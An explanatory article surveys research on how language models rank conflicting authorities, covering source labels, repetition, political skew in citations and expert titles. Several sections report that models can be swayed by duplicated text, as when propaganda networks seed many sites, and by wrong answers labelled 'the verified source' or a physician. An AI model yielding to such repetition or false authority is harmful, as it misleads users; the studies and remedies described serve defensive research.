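# How language models weigh competing authorities when credible sources disagree

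## What it means for a model to rank authorities

A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draws on many sources, and good sources often disagree. An authority is a source whose claims carry weight because of its standing, such as a government agency, a court, a professional society, a journal, a practitioner or sometimes a crowd. A model ranks authorities when its answer favors one over another partly because of their standing. The ranking may never have been written down, and the user may see no sign of it.

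Credible sources disagree about whether a 45-year-old woman of average risk, with no symptoms, should have routine mammograms. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a federal panel that grades preventive care, recommends one every other year from 40 to 74 in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024). The American College of Physicians, in *New guidance from ACP* (2026), recommends routine screening only from 50 to 74. It advises women in their forties to discuss their own risk with a doctor, because harms such as false positives and overtreatment may outweigh the uncertain benefits at that age. The Associated Press reported in *When should you get a mammogram?* (2026) that other health groups recommend starting at 45.

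A model that receives this question can pick one answer, blend the two, report both or decline. Picking the Task Force's answer gives the woman a clear instruction but hides an ongoing dispute. Blending the two ("most women start somewhere in their forties") gives her advice that neither body offers. Reporting both is more honest, but it leaves her to choose between two expert bodies unless the model also explains why they differ. Declining withholds advice she could have used. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) argues for reporting both. It says a model should notice the conflict, locate the passages that cause it and give a distinct answer for each side.

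Models do not reliably decline to answer when they have no grounds for an answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on pairs of tables that contradicted each other about invented people, places and products. Nothing in the input could settle which table was right, and one of the options was "Can't be answered". When the tables carried no source, seven models put less than 3% of their probability on that option, and only one, Qwen2.5 32B, put more than half on it. These are fairly small models from 2024 and early 2025, and they were not allowed to reason before answering, so a newer model that can reason first may well decline more often.

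### The basic terms

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and papers. In post-training, the developer trains it further on sample answers and ratings of its own answers until it behaves as an assistant. Both stages shape the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, and *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, the information in front of the model when it answers.

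Some of that information comes from the user. Some comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator (a business that builds a product on someone else's model) places before the user's messages. Some comes from retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the input before the model answers. Papers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

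A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between any two of these bodies of information. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) separates internal conflict, between a retrieved document and the model's stored knowledge, from external conflict, between two retrieved documents. The mammogram question can produce an internal conflict if a model whose training text includes the Task Force's 2024 statement retrieves only the College's 2026 guidance, or an external conflict if a search returns both documents.

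Experiments have not settled whether models favor stored knowledge or retrieved documents when the two conflict. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes studies in which models relied too heavily on stored knowledge, and others in which they followed the documents. It also describes a study by Xie and colleagues in which models readily accepted a coherent document that contradicted their stored knowledge when it was the only evidence, but returned to the stored answer when the input included evidence for both sides. A model's response to one contrary source is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle two that disagree.

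A source label is the words that identify where a claim comes from, such as "a board-certified physician" or the name of a journal. To measure the label's effect, researchers hold the content fixed and change only the label. If a model gives an answer 50% probability without labels and 65% with them, the 15-point difference is the model's source preference. Researchers then compare source types in pairs to produce a credibility ranking. "Preference" here means a measured change in output and does not imply that the model has wishes or beliefs, a reservation Schuster and colleagues also make.

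### Kinds of authority, and two grounds for it

Different types of sources get their authority from different things. A government agency has a legal mandate, and its statements sometimes have legal effects. A professional society speaks for a body of practitioners (the College has 163,000 members) and has their expertise, along with their outlook and sometimes their interests. Agencies and societies can disagree, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Academy of Pediatrics have over childhood vaccines. A journal mostly adds its reputation to claims that other people make. The College published its mammogram guidance in *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the Task Force published its own in *JAMA*, so a model can encounter a single recommendation attributed to either the group that issued it or the journal. A practitioner may know less of the literature than a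 committee does but can examine the patient, which is partly why the College advises women in their forties to consult their own doctors. A crowd's authority comes from the number of people in it, since no member has much alone.

Across these types, a source's word can carry weight because there is evidence that the source tends to be right or because a rule makes its word count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma (2024) gives the example of an oncologist who tells a patient that she has cancer, which is a reason to believe it, and of a judge who tells a witness to answer a question, which is a reason to answer. He argues that the two kinds of authority are logically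 independent. The oncologist has authority only if her views on the matter are more likely to be correct than the patient's, and she is no less an expert if all her patients ignore her advice. The judge's authority doesn't depend on being more likely to be right than the witness.

Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive gives a content-independent reason to comply, meaning that the duty comes from who issued the directive, whatever it requires. Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher whose account has been the most influential, also argued that a directive replaces some of the other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Himma rejects Raz's claim that people may not act on the replaced reasons, and holds instead that a directive is authoritative only if a sanction backs it. On either account, a directive has force even when it is mistaken, which is the property that matters here.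 For example, a higher court's precedent binds the courts below it whether or not their judges find it convincing.

The Task Force has authority on both grounds. Its recommendation is evidence about what is good for the woman of 45, and it also sets a rule for insurers, most of which must cover a service graded A or B at no cost to the patient, as AcademyHealth explains in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). Mammograms from age 40 got a B, and the grade triggered wider coverage, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*. If the woman asks whether she should have the scan, the College's view competes with the Task Force's. If she asks whether her insurer has to pay for it, the College's view hardly matters, even if the College is right about the medicine. A model that weighs the two bodies the same way for both questions has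 misread the question about coverage.

An operator can also create a rule of this sort. A hospital that writes "follow the Task Force on screening" into its system prompt makes the Task Force the authority on screening within that product. The hospital might do this for consistency or to limit liability, whether or not the Task Force is correct more often than other sources.

### Combining sources that disagree

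When authority rests on being right, probability theory gives a standard way to combine sources. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely beforehand. A source that is right 90% of the time would back A with probability 0.9 if A were true and 0.1 if B were true, so its backing multiplies the odds on A by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. A source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds on whichever answer it backs by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3. If the sources are independent, the odds on A are multiplied by the factor for each source that backs A and divided by the factor for each source that backs B. If the first source backs A and the second backs B, the odds on A are 9 ÷ (7/3), or 27 to 7, which is a 79% probability that the stronger source is right.

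| Weaker sources (70%) opposing one strong source (90%) | Odds that the strong source is right | Probability, if all are independent | Probability, if the weaker ones are copies of one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 to 7 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 81 to 49 | 62% | 79% |
| 3 | 243 to 343 | 41% | 79% |

The table gives the odds for independent sources. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, in which the strong source has a weight of about 2.20 and each weaker one about 0.85. It therefore takes three weaker sources to outvote the strong one. Dietrich (2006), in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, credits the rule to work by Nitzan and Paroush in 1982 and by Shapley and Grofman in 1984. He notes that it reduces to following the expert if one source is far more competent than the rest, and to a simple majority vote if all are about equally competent.

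Dietrich shows that the weights do not depend on how likely each answer seemed beforehand or how bad each kind of mistake would be. These only set the threshold that the total must pass. This distinction helps with medical questions, where people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree on how strong it should be before acting on it.

In the last column of the table, the sources are copies. If three websites reproduce one press release, the second and third would match the first whether the release was true or false, so each of those two contributes a factor of 1 and the figure returns to 79%. The philosopher Alvin Goldman makes the same point without arithmetic in *Experts* (2001), using the examples of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes and a rumour that a listener hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically. Neither the followers' agreement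 nor the rumour's repetition should make the listener more confident.

Real sources usually fall between independence and copying. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe voter independence, the premise behind the classical argument for the wisdom of crowds, as "notoriously violated". On more defensible premises, they prove a weaker theorem, that large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. In the mammogram case, the College built its guidance partly on systematic reviews that the Task Force had used, according to NEJM Clinician. Because both bodies read the same trials, agreement between them would have been weaker evidence than it appeared.

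The result can also be sensitive to assumptions other than independence. The calculation takes the 90% and 70% accuracies as known. If the three weaker sources were 75% accurate instead, the probability that the strong source is right when all three disagree with it would fall from 41% to 25%. If they were 65% accurate, it would rise to 58%, making the strong source's answer the more likely one. The calculation also assumes even odds at the outset. If other evidence already favoured the strong source's answer by 3 to 1, that answer would have a 68% chance of being right, even with three independent sources at the original 70% accuracy against it. Finally, each source must be equally reliable whichever answer is true, which is doubtful for a body with a known leaning.

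Nobody hands a model these accuracy figures. Goldman's paper is about a layperson in much the same position, facing two experts who disagree, and it lists five kinds of evidence that such a person could use:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

A bare source label conveys little beyond the source's credentials. The arguments are often of limited use to Goldman's layperson, who cannot check the technical premises. A language model may be better placed to judge them, since its training text includes much of the technical literature. This affects how much deference is reasonable, meaning how much weight a claim should get because of who makes it, beyond the evidence and reasons given. The better a model can assess those reasons itself, the less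 it needs the source label.

An authority's standing can also change while its name stays the same. In November 2026 the Task Force held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025, with eight new members. According to AcademyHealth, some members objected that federal health officials had edited one of its recommendations, and one warned that political edits could make people stop seeing the panel as independent. A model trained mostly on text from before these events has learned to associate the Task Force's name with an earlier panel's record.

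The calculation also assumes that exactly one answer is correct, which is probably false for mammograms. *Breast Cancer Recommendations Fuel Debate Over Who Should Write Screening Guidelines* (2026), from the University of Vermont, reports Jan Carney, the College's president, as saying that organisations may read the same evidence differently because of their perspectives and criteria. Two radiology societies want screening every year from 40 and warn that the College's advice may contribute to thousands of additional deaths a year, according to The ASCO Post's *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*. The disagreement is partly about how many lives earlier screening saves, and the calculation applies to that factual question. But it is also about how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one cancer early, and a source's accuracy rate has no clear meaning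 for that question. A model therefore serves the woman of 45 better by explaining the trade-off than by working out which body is more often right.

### Explicit, learned and tunable rankings

A model's ranking of authorities can be explicit, learned, or tunable, in any combination. It is explicit if somebody wrote it down in a developer's published policy or a system prompt, learned if the model absorbed it from data, and tunable if a prompt or further training can change it. For example, a developer may write a rule and train a model on it, which makes the ranking both explicit and learned. If an operator can then override the rule for one product, the ranking is also tunable.

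A model's own account of its ranking is weak evidence of how it behaves. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' behaviour when those sources contradicted each other. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference pointed the same way as the behaviour but was stronger. In 38, the two pointed in opposite directions and both were statistically significant. These reversals tended to come from models whose behaviour differed from the rest, so the models looked more alike in their stated preferences than in their behaviour.

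Schuster and colleagues hold that training text reflects human judgments of credibility and that models learn their ranking of sources from it. This is plausible, but their experiment measured the preferences of finished models and did not trace them back to the data. Their evidence on whether the ranking can be adjusted is more direct. Instructing models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard mere repetition shifted their answers, though in most cases not far enough to restore the ranking they had shown without repetition. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt about credibility came much closer. Schuster and colleagues do not say which ranking a model ought to have, because they think no perfect ranking exists apart from context. They note that interest groups can capture an institution and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official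 view.

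## Which kinds of source models prefer, and how repetition changes it

A model might pick one of two conflicting claims because it matches the model's stored knowledge or is more plausible, regardless of who made it. To remove both influences, Schuster and colleagues took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities from NeoQA, a dataset of fictional news, and changed one detail at a time to another plausible value. For example, two tables describing Sarah Kim, a small business owner, agree on her height, education and hair colour, but one gives her birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The full set has 7,440 such pairs. When the tables carried no source, each of the 13 models chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time, so the models had little overall preference for either the original or the altered values.

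The sources are also fictional. They come in four types: government agencies (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers with names built on common American patterns, private individuals, and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505. A real newspaper would bring its reputation and political associations into the test, whereas an invented one gives the model little to go on except its type. When asked to sort the invented names by type, every model was right at least 98% of the time.

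### How the measure works

Each input contains the two tables, a question and two possible answers, A and B. The model must reply with one letter. Schuster and colleagues record the probability that the model gives each letter and rescale the two so that they add up to 100%. They do this with and without source labels, and the source preference is the difference:

source preference = P(A, with labels) − P(A, without labels)

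A positive number means that A's source influenced the model more than B's source did. The researchers show every pair in both orders and average the results.

Some invented figures show why the researchers subtract the probability a model gives without source labels. Suppose a model without labels gives the 1986 date a probability of 60%, partly because that table comes first and many models lean towards one position. The researchers then label the 1986 table with the Civil Registry and the 1987 table with a social media user, and the probability rises to 72%, a preference of 12 points for the registry. With the tables in the opposite order, labelling raises the probability from 42% to 56%, a preference of 14 points, so the average preference is 13 points. From the labelled answers alone, the researchers could not tell how much of the 72% or the 56% came from the registry's name.

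The 13 models come from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and have 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Schuster and colleagues report a result only if it is statistically significant in at least 10 of the 13.

### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured a table with a source of any type over one marked "No source available". Government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model's preferences were transitive, so a model that favoured agencies over newspapers and newspapers over individuals also favoured agencies over individuals. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

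The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the prompt, but some individual models' rankings changed. Of the 13 models, 12 kept their own ranking when the answers were numbered 1 and 2 instead of lettered, 10 kept it when the instruction was reworded, and 8 kept it when the instruction no longer mentioned sources. That last version also replaced the unsourced table's header, "No source available", with a blank. Almost all models still favoured institutions over the blank, but a private person's name or a user's handle no longer helped reliably. Part of the apparent value of having any source may therefore have come from the original header, which read like a warning.

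The order of preference can also be consistent even when some of the differences are small. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government source over no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4.

The ranking compares types of source without any information about their expertise or other qualities. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They trusted an individual over a newspaper because of who he was and what the question was about, an effect that can't be measured with invented names. A civil registry is also an unusually good source for a date of birth, so some of the models' preference for government sources may be reasonable.

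Forcing models to choose does not explain how they rank sources. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which most models hardly used, 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking as before. Source labels made little difference to how often most models declined, but a few declined less often with labels and others more often. Qwen2.5 32B put 59% of its probability on declining without labels and 46% with them, while the smaller Qwen2.5 14B went from 46% to 56%. Answering more readily with labels is defensible, since there are some grounds for a guess when one source is a registry and the other an anonymous user, but declining more often is harder to justify.

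Across all the contrasts tested, the models agreed with each other more in their stated preferences (0.77) than in their behaviour (0.59). For instance, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people's claims over older people's in practice, but when asked, both said older people were more credible.

### Popularity

All 13 models leaned towards the more popular source. They preferred newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and users with 1,000 or more followers over those with fewer than 100. To check that the models were not simply drawn to big numbers, Schuster and colleagues kept the newspapers' figures but replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID", and the preference disappeared.

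Whether a model should use popularity this way depends on how well it indicates accuracy. A large newspaper probably has more staff to check facts and more readers to complain about errors, so circulation may be some evidence of accuracy. A follower count is weaker evidence, since followers may accept whatever a user posts, as the disciples in Goldman's example accept whatever their guru says.

Other traits of a source mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured local newspapers, older people, women and holders of academic titles. The preference for women differs from that of human audiences, who found men more credible in studies that Schuster and colleagues cite.

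### One table shown twice

The preference for government sources disappeared with repetition. Schuster and colleagues set a table from a government source, the most favoured type, against social media users, the least favoured, in three ways: two users each had their own table with the same content, a single table carried both users' names, or one user's table appeared twice. They compared each result with that of one government table against one user's table.

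The earlier calculation for combining sources gives a standard for judging the results. If the agency is 90% accurate and each user is 70% accurate, a second independent user who agrees with the first should lower the probability that the agency is right by 17 percentage points, while a second copy of the first user's table should not change that probability.

| What opposes the government table | Average change in the models' preference (points) | Change that the calculation gives (points) |
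|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 33.9 | 17 |
| Two users named on one table | 6.2 | 17 |
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 | 0 |

The value of 17 depends on the assumed accuracies, but the pattern in the last column does not. Two users who agree provide the same evidence whether their names appear on one table or two. Yet all 13 models switched from the government's answer to the users' answer when the two users had separate tables, and did so again when both tables came from the same user. When both names were on one table, the models stayed with the government's answer. Most of the apparent respect for a majority when two users had separate tables therefore seems to be a response to seeing the same text twice.

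When Schuster and colleagues gave models a repeated table without a source and a single table with one, most models chose the repeated table. The effect of repetition was even stronger when neither table had a source, so source labels reduced the effect but usually didn't outweigh it. People show a similar bias, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before, sometimes even when they have reason to doubt its source.

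The finding matters for retrieval because somebody who wants a claim to prevail can publish it on many sites. Schuster and colleagues connect their result to a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, about a Moscow-based network whose propaganda had reached Western chatbots. But their experiment repeated tables word for word, and copies on the web often differ in wording, so it does not establish how strongly a paraphrase would influence a model.

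### Two remedies for repetition

In the experiment, software could have deleted the duplicate before the model saw it. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt it would work in real searches, where copies are harder to identify. A filter that removed matching claims regardless of source would also discard real agreement between independent bodies. The researchers tried to change the model's response instead.

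The simpler remedy is a prompt telling the models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess those sources' credibility, and not let mere repetition affect their choice. This moved the models back towards their original ranking of sources, and it helped more against a repeated table than against two separate users, as it should. But only the largest Llama model (70 billion parameters) returned to the order it had shown without repetition. A shorter prompt that mentioned credibility but not repetition was slightly less effective.

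The other remedy adds training. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, the student, and kept the original unchanged as its teacher. They gave the student the same conflicts with and without one table repeated, and penalised it for departing from the teacher's answer to the version without repetition. The penalty had a weight of one-fifth when the student's version had no repetition, to preserve its ranking of sources, and four-fifths when it did, to make repetition irrelevant. The training conflicts used only newspapers and private individuals, so the researchers tested the student on government agencies and social media users to see whether the training generalised. They gave it the shorter credibility prompt during the test.

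The training largely removed the effect of repetition. In conflicts between a government table and a table without a source, that effect fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points in the original model to 9.55 in the student. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government table, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. In conflicts between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for government grew from 3.4 points to 9.1. The whole procedure took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

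These figures come from one small model and one kind of question. The method also trains the model to keep its original ranking of sources. If the model wrongly favours agencies on some subject, the training will keep repetition from changing that preference too.

### Real newspapers and news sites

Invented names isolate the type of source, but users mostly meet real organisations, whose reputations a model has absorbed in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six developers on news outlets, journals and online shops. Some questions were direct, such as which of two outlets has higher journalistic standards. In other trials, the model saw two versions of a news story with the same meaning, each attributed to a different outlet, and had to choose which met higher standards. A model that judged only the content would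 have no reason to favour either outlet over many trials.

Most of the larger models had strong preferences, and these models tended to rank the outlets similarly. The smaller Llama and Qwen models were closer to indifferent. Preferences were stronger for news outlets than for journals or shops, and preferences among journals changed with the subject of the paper. As in the experiment with invented sources, models stated stronger preferences when asked directly than they showed in their behaviour, and some models' answers matched their behaviour much better than others' did.

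Whether a model recognized an outlet depended on how its name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the label gave the full name, but this preference almost vanished when the label was the service's X handle, @apfactcheck (53%), or the address of its X page (51%). Khan and colleagues see a risk of impersonation, since a model that responds to how a name looks may also give weight to a fake account with a convincing name.

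They also replaced the outlets' names with credentials, and the results were less consistent than those for popularity among invented sources. Some models favoured outlets with more followers, and others favoured outlets with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured fewer followers when asked directly but more when it had to choose between sources. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the label gave the number of years or the founding date. Language models therefore do not consistently prefer popular sources, at least when a follower count replaces the outlet's name.

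Khan and colleagues tested models on 3,855 real news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. For each event, the model received one article of each kind and had to choose one. In different runs, the researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them so that a right-leaning article might carry a left-leaning outlet's name. Most models chose right-leaning articles less often than the others, and showing the names widened the gap. After the swaps, models often chose right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to change their choices.

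Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar pattern in the citations that models attach to their answers. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events of 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article that could answer it. Human raters judged the two articles equally relevant in 94% of a sample. The researchers then counted citations and calculated

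citation preference = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (all citations)

The index was positive for every model, from 5% for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5 14B, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. An index of 10.6% means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article and 45 to the right-leaning one. The skew is modest, but a model could cite both articles in the same answer, which pulls the index towards zero.

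Removing the outlets' names eliminated most of the skew. Swapping the names lowered the index by about as much again, so most of the effect came from the name rather than the text. GPT-4o identified an article's leaning 64% of the time from the text alone and nearly 100% of the time from the outlet's name alone. Dai and colleagues also ran the articles through six ordinary search algorithms, which match documents to a question by words or meaning. The algorithms' skews were small and went in both directions, and changing the names had little effect on most of them. Telling the language models to avoid bias made their skew worse in nearly all cases. Dai and colleagues still advise against hiding outlets' names as a general fix, because names also help separate reputable journalism from unreliable pages.

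Neither experiment establishes that the models were responding to politics. AllSides rates an outlet's political leaning, not its accuracy. If the left-leaning and centrist outlets in these collections also had better reputations for accuracy, a model that favoured reputable sources would produce the same skew. Khan and colleagues asked for journalistic standards in their controlled tests, which encourages models to favour reputable sources. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare outlets with equal reputations but different political leanings.

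Both groups found stronger preferences in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family, so today's much larger systems might have stronger preferences still. All of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model's ranking has to be measured separately, because Khan and colleagues found that two models built on the same Llama base had markedly different preferences after different post-training.

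### The user, the document and stored knowledge

In ordinary use, a prompt can also contain claims from the user. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families weigh such claims against documents and the models' own knowledge. The models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Each question appeared alone, with a claim from the user, with a claim from a document, or with both. The claims had closely matched wording, so the main difference was whether the prompt attributed a claim to the user or to a document.

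They estimated from the answers how much each source raised the odds of a correct reply. For GPT-4o on everyday knowledge, the odds were about 70 times as high when the model already had the right answer as when it didn't. A correct claim from a document multiplied the odds by 10.5, and one from the user by 7.9. Stored knowledge therefore accounts for 70 ÷ (70 + 10.5 + 7.9), or 79%, of the sum of the three ratios. Its average share across all models and both sets of questions was 44%. These shares probably overstate the influence of stored knowledge somewhat, because the estimate compares a right stored answer with a wrong one, but a correct outside claim with no claim.

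Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The difference was usually modest, with the user's influence averaging about 0.9 times the document's. Post-training increased documents' advantage. In the Llama family the ratio fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 after it, so those models went from favouring users to favouring documents. Schuster and colleagues mention an earlier study in which models instead favoured the user over a knowledge base. In their own test of a table from "User" against one from "AI Assistant", smaller models mostly followed the assistant and larger ones the user, except that all the Gemma models followed the user.

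Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers write the claims. When Li and colleagues replaced bare statements of an answer with sentences that fitted the question, users and documents became almost equally influential. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that how firmly a model appears to hold to its stored knowledge can depend on whether a conflicting document merely swaps one name for another or tells a coherent alternative story. A source preference measured with bare claims or tables may therefore shrink when the sources explain their claims, as agencies and medical societies normally do.

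The models' accuracy depended less on which source they favoured than on how readily they accepted claims from either. When a model had the right answer and was shown a wrong claim, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average, depending on the source and the question set. When it had the wrong answer and was shown a correct claim, it adopted the correction 78% to 90% of the time. Li and colleagues call such models "impressionable".

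Further training on examples with right, wrong and conflicting claims made Qwen3 8B better at resisting wrong claims but less willing to accept correction. It kept a correct answer against a wrong claim 67% of the time, up from 18%, but took up right answers 65% of the time, down from 92%. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the documents in a product are wrong. With a carefully maintained medical library, it could easily do more harm than good.

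### What chatbots with search cite

Audits of commercial products measure the same ranking less precisely. An audit counts the sources a chatbot cites. It covers current products and real questions but does not hold content fixed. A chatbot may cite a government page because the model favours governments, because the search engine ranked the page first, or because nobody else had published the answer. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sources of Truth* that people use the model through a product whose search software affects which sources appear.

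Nguyen and colleagues asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview 20 English questions about mental health in June and July 2026. Government and public health bodies received 22.6% of the citations, the same share as commercial health sites, and academic sources received 21.6%. Encyclopedias received 3.9%, and social media and video 3.0%. The products differed most in these last two categories. Wikipedia accounted for 6.1% of ChatGPT's citations and at most 0.5% of those from each of the other two products. Social media and video made up 8.2% of the AI Overview's citations, nearly all of it YouTube. Commercial sites had their largest share, 33.7%, on questions about medication, where they note that commercial incentives are probably strongest.

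Official sources also did well on a wider range of subjects. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, and the rest went to thousands of other sites. Within the top 25, government sites received 33.0% of citations (about 8% of the total), Wikipedia 15.2% (about 4%) and social media, including Reddit and YouTube, 8.8% (about 2%).

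How often models cite Reddit depends heavily on the product and the question. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 on questions from people seeking advice, and only 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) went to Reddit. The models cited sites such as those of the US tax authority and Britain's National Health Service much more often. On shopping questions, however, Reddit's share of citations grew by at least 73% between October 2025 and January 2026 across seven AI products, according to a Search Engine Land column by an employee of Tinuiti, a marketing firm with an interest in the subject. That figure is the rate of growth, not the size of the share.

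Official sources may be less prominent in languages other than English. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), news media received 28.8% of citations, social media and independent creators 16.4%, and government institutions 4.5%. The questions differed from those in the English audits, so language alone may not explain the difference.

Some of the cited pages may repeat one another. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the pages they could retrieve through an AI-text detector, which flagged about 16% of them, and 28% of those that Copilot cited. They did not test whether these pages repeated one another. If many do, a chatbot with search could find the same unsupported claim on several sites under different names. This would resemble the two-user test, in which all 13 models abandoned the government's answer.

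## How far an expert's title moves an answer

The invented agencies, newspapers and social media users in the earlier experiments came with no sign of expertise. Other researchers have tested expertise by changing only the rank of the person who backs an answer.

### Ladders of rank

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in medicine, law and algebra. Each question appeared once alone, four times with a single line endorsing the right answer, and four times with a single line endorsing a wrong one. The endorsements gave no reasons. In medicine, the four endorsers were a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. In law they ranged from an undergraduate to a senior legal counsel, and in algebra from a high-school student to a professor.

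The clearest results come from a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 54.3% without help on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Speaker | Change when the speaker is right (points) | Change when the speaker is wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

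The model's accuracy fell by 12.7 points when a first-year student backed the right answer. The paper's full results list this fall, but its text describes the student's effect as near zero. Two Gemma models also did worse on these questions when a first-year student was right, and slightly better when the student was wrong, so the student's low rank seems to have made the models less likely to choose the student's answer.

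The physician's errors also made DeepSeek-R1 more confident. Mammen and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one option. A wrong answer from the physician lowered the model's entropy by 0.26, while wrong answers from the students and the resident raised it by 0.11 to 0.13.

Law showed a similar pattern. Gemma 3 12B scored 46% on law exam questions without help, about 98% when a senior counsel backed the right answer, and about 6% when the counsel backed a wrong one. A wrong answer from an undergraduate lowered its score by 15 points, compared with 40 for the counsel. The effect didn't always increase with rank, since a third-year student's wrong answers lowered the score more than a law clerk's. In algebra, rank hardly affected DeepSeek-R1's score. A correct hint raised it by 56 points when it came from a high-school student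 and by 59 when it came from a professor. The model scored only 28% on these questions without help, and a model that can't work out an answer may accept a hint from almost any source.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason are about as susceptible as others. Their method doesn't really test this, because they measured the probability of each answer letter without letting the models write out any reasoning. The largest models they tested also have only 32 billion parameters.

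### Friends, experts and other models

Expertise also changes how much weight a group's opinion carries. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models how a group had answered a yes-or-no question. The group consisted of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models, who all gave the same answer. That answer was right half the time, at random. There were 300 questions each on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment.

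When the prompt gave a wrong answer from nine experts, the models repeated it on 36.5% of the reading questions, compared with 16.0% when the answer came from nine other language models. The rates were 39.0% and 15.5% for reasoning, and 63.9% and 38.7% for moral judgment. Nine friends had about the same effect as nine language models. With no opinions in the prompt, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so the experts misled them on about 25 more questions in a hundred, and the friends and language models on only a few more.

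In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested usually kept the answer they had given without any opinions. They changed it on 7% to 13% of questions when the person was an expert and on 4% to 10% when the person was a friend. Between 81% and 95% of the changes were towards the expert's answer, but only 28% to 40% were towards the friend's, so a friend's opinion had less influence than another language model's.

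A user's claim to be an expert may count for less than a label that seems to come from outside the conversation. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kumar and Chopra gave eight models a wrong answer to trivia questions they had answered correctly. Attributing the wrong answer to "the verified source" changed 45% to 88% of the correct answers in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and to be "pretty sure". The two prompts also differ in confidence, so the gap can't be attributed to the speaker alone. Kumar and Chopra also cite an earlier study in which stated expertise alone had little effect.

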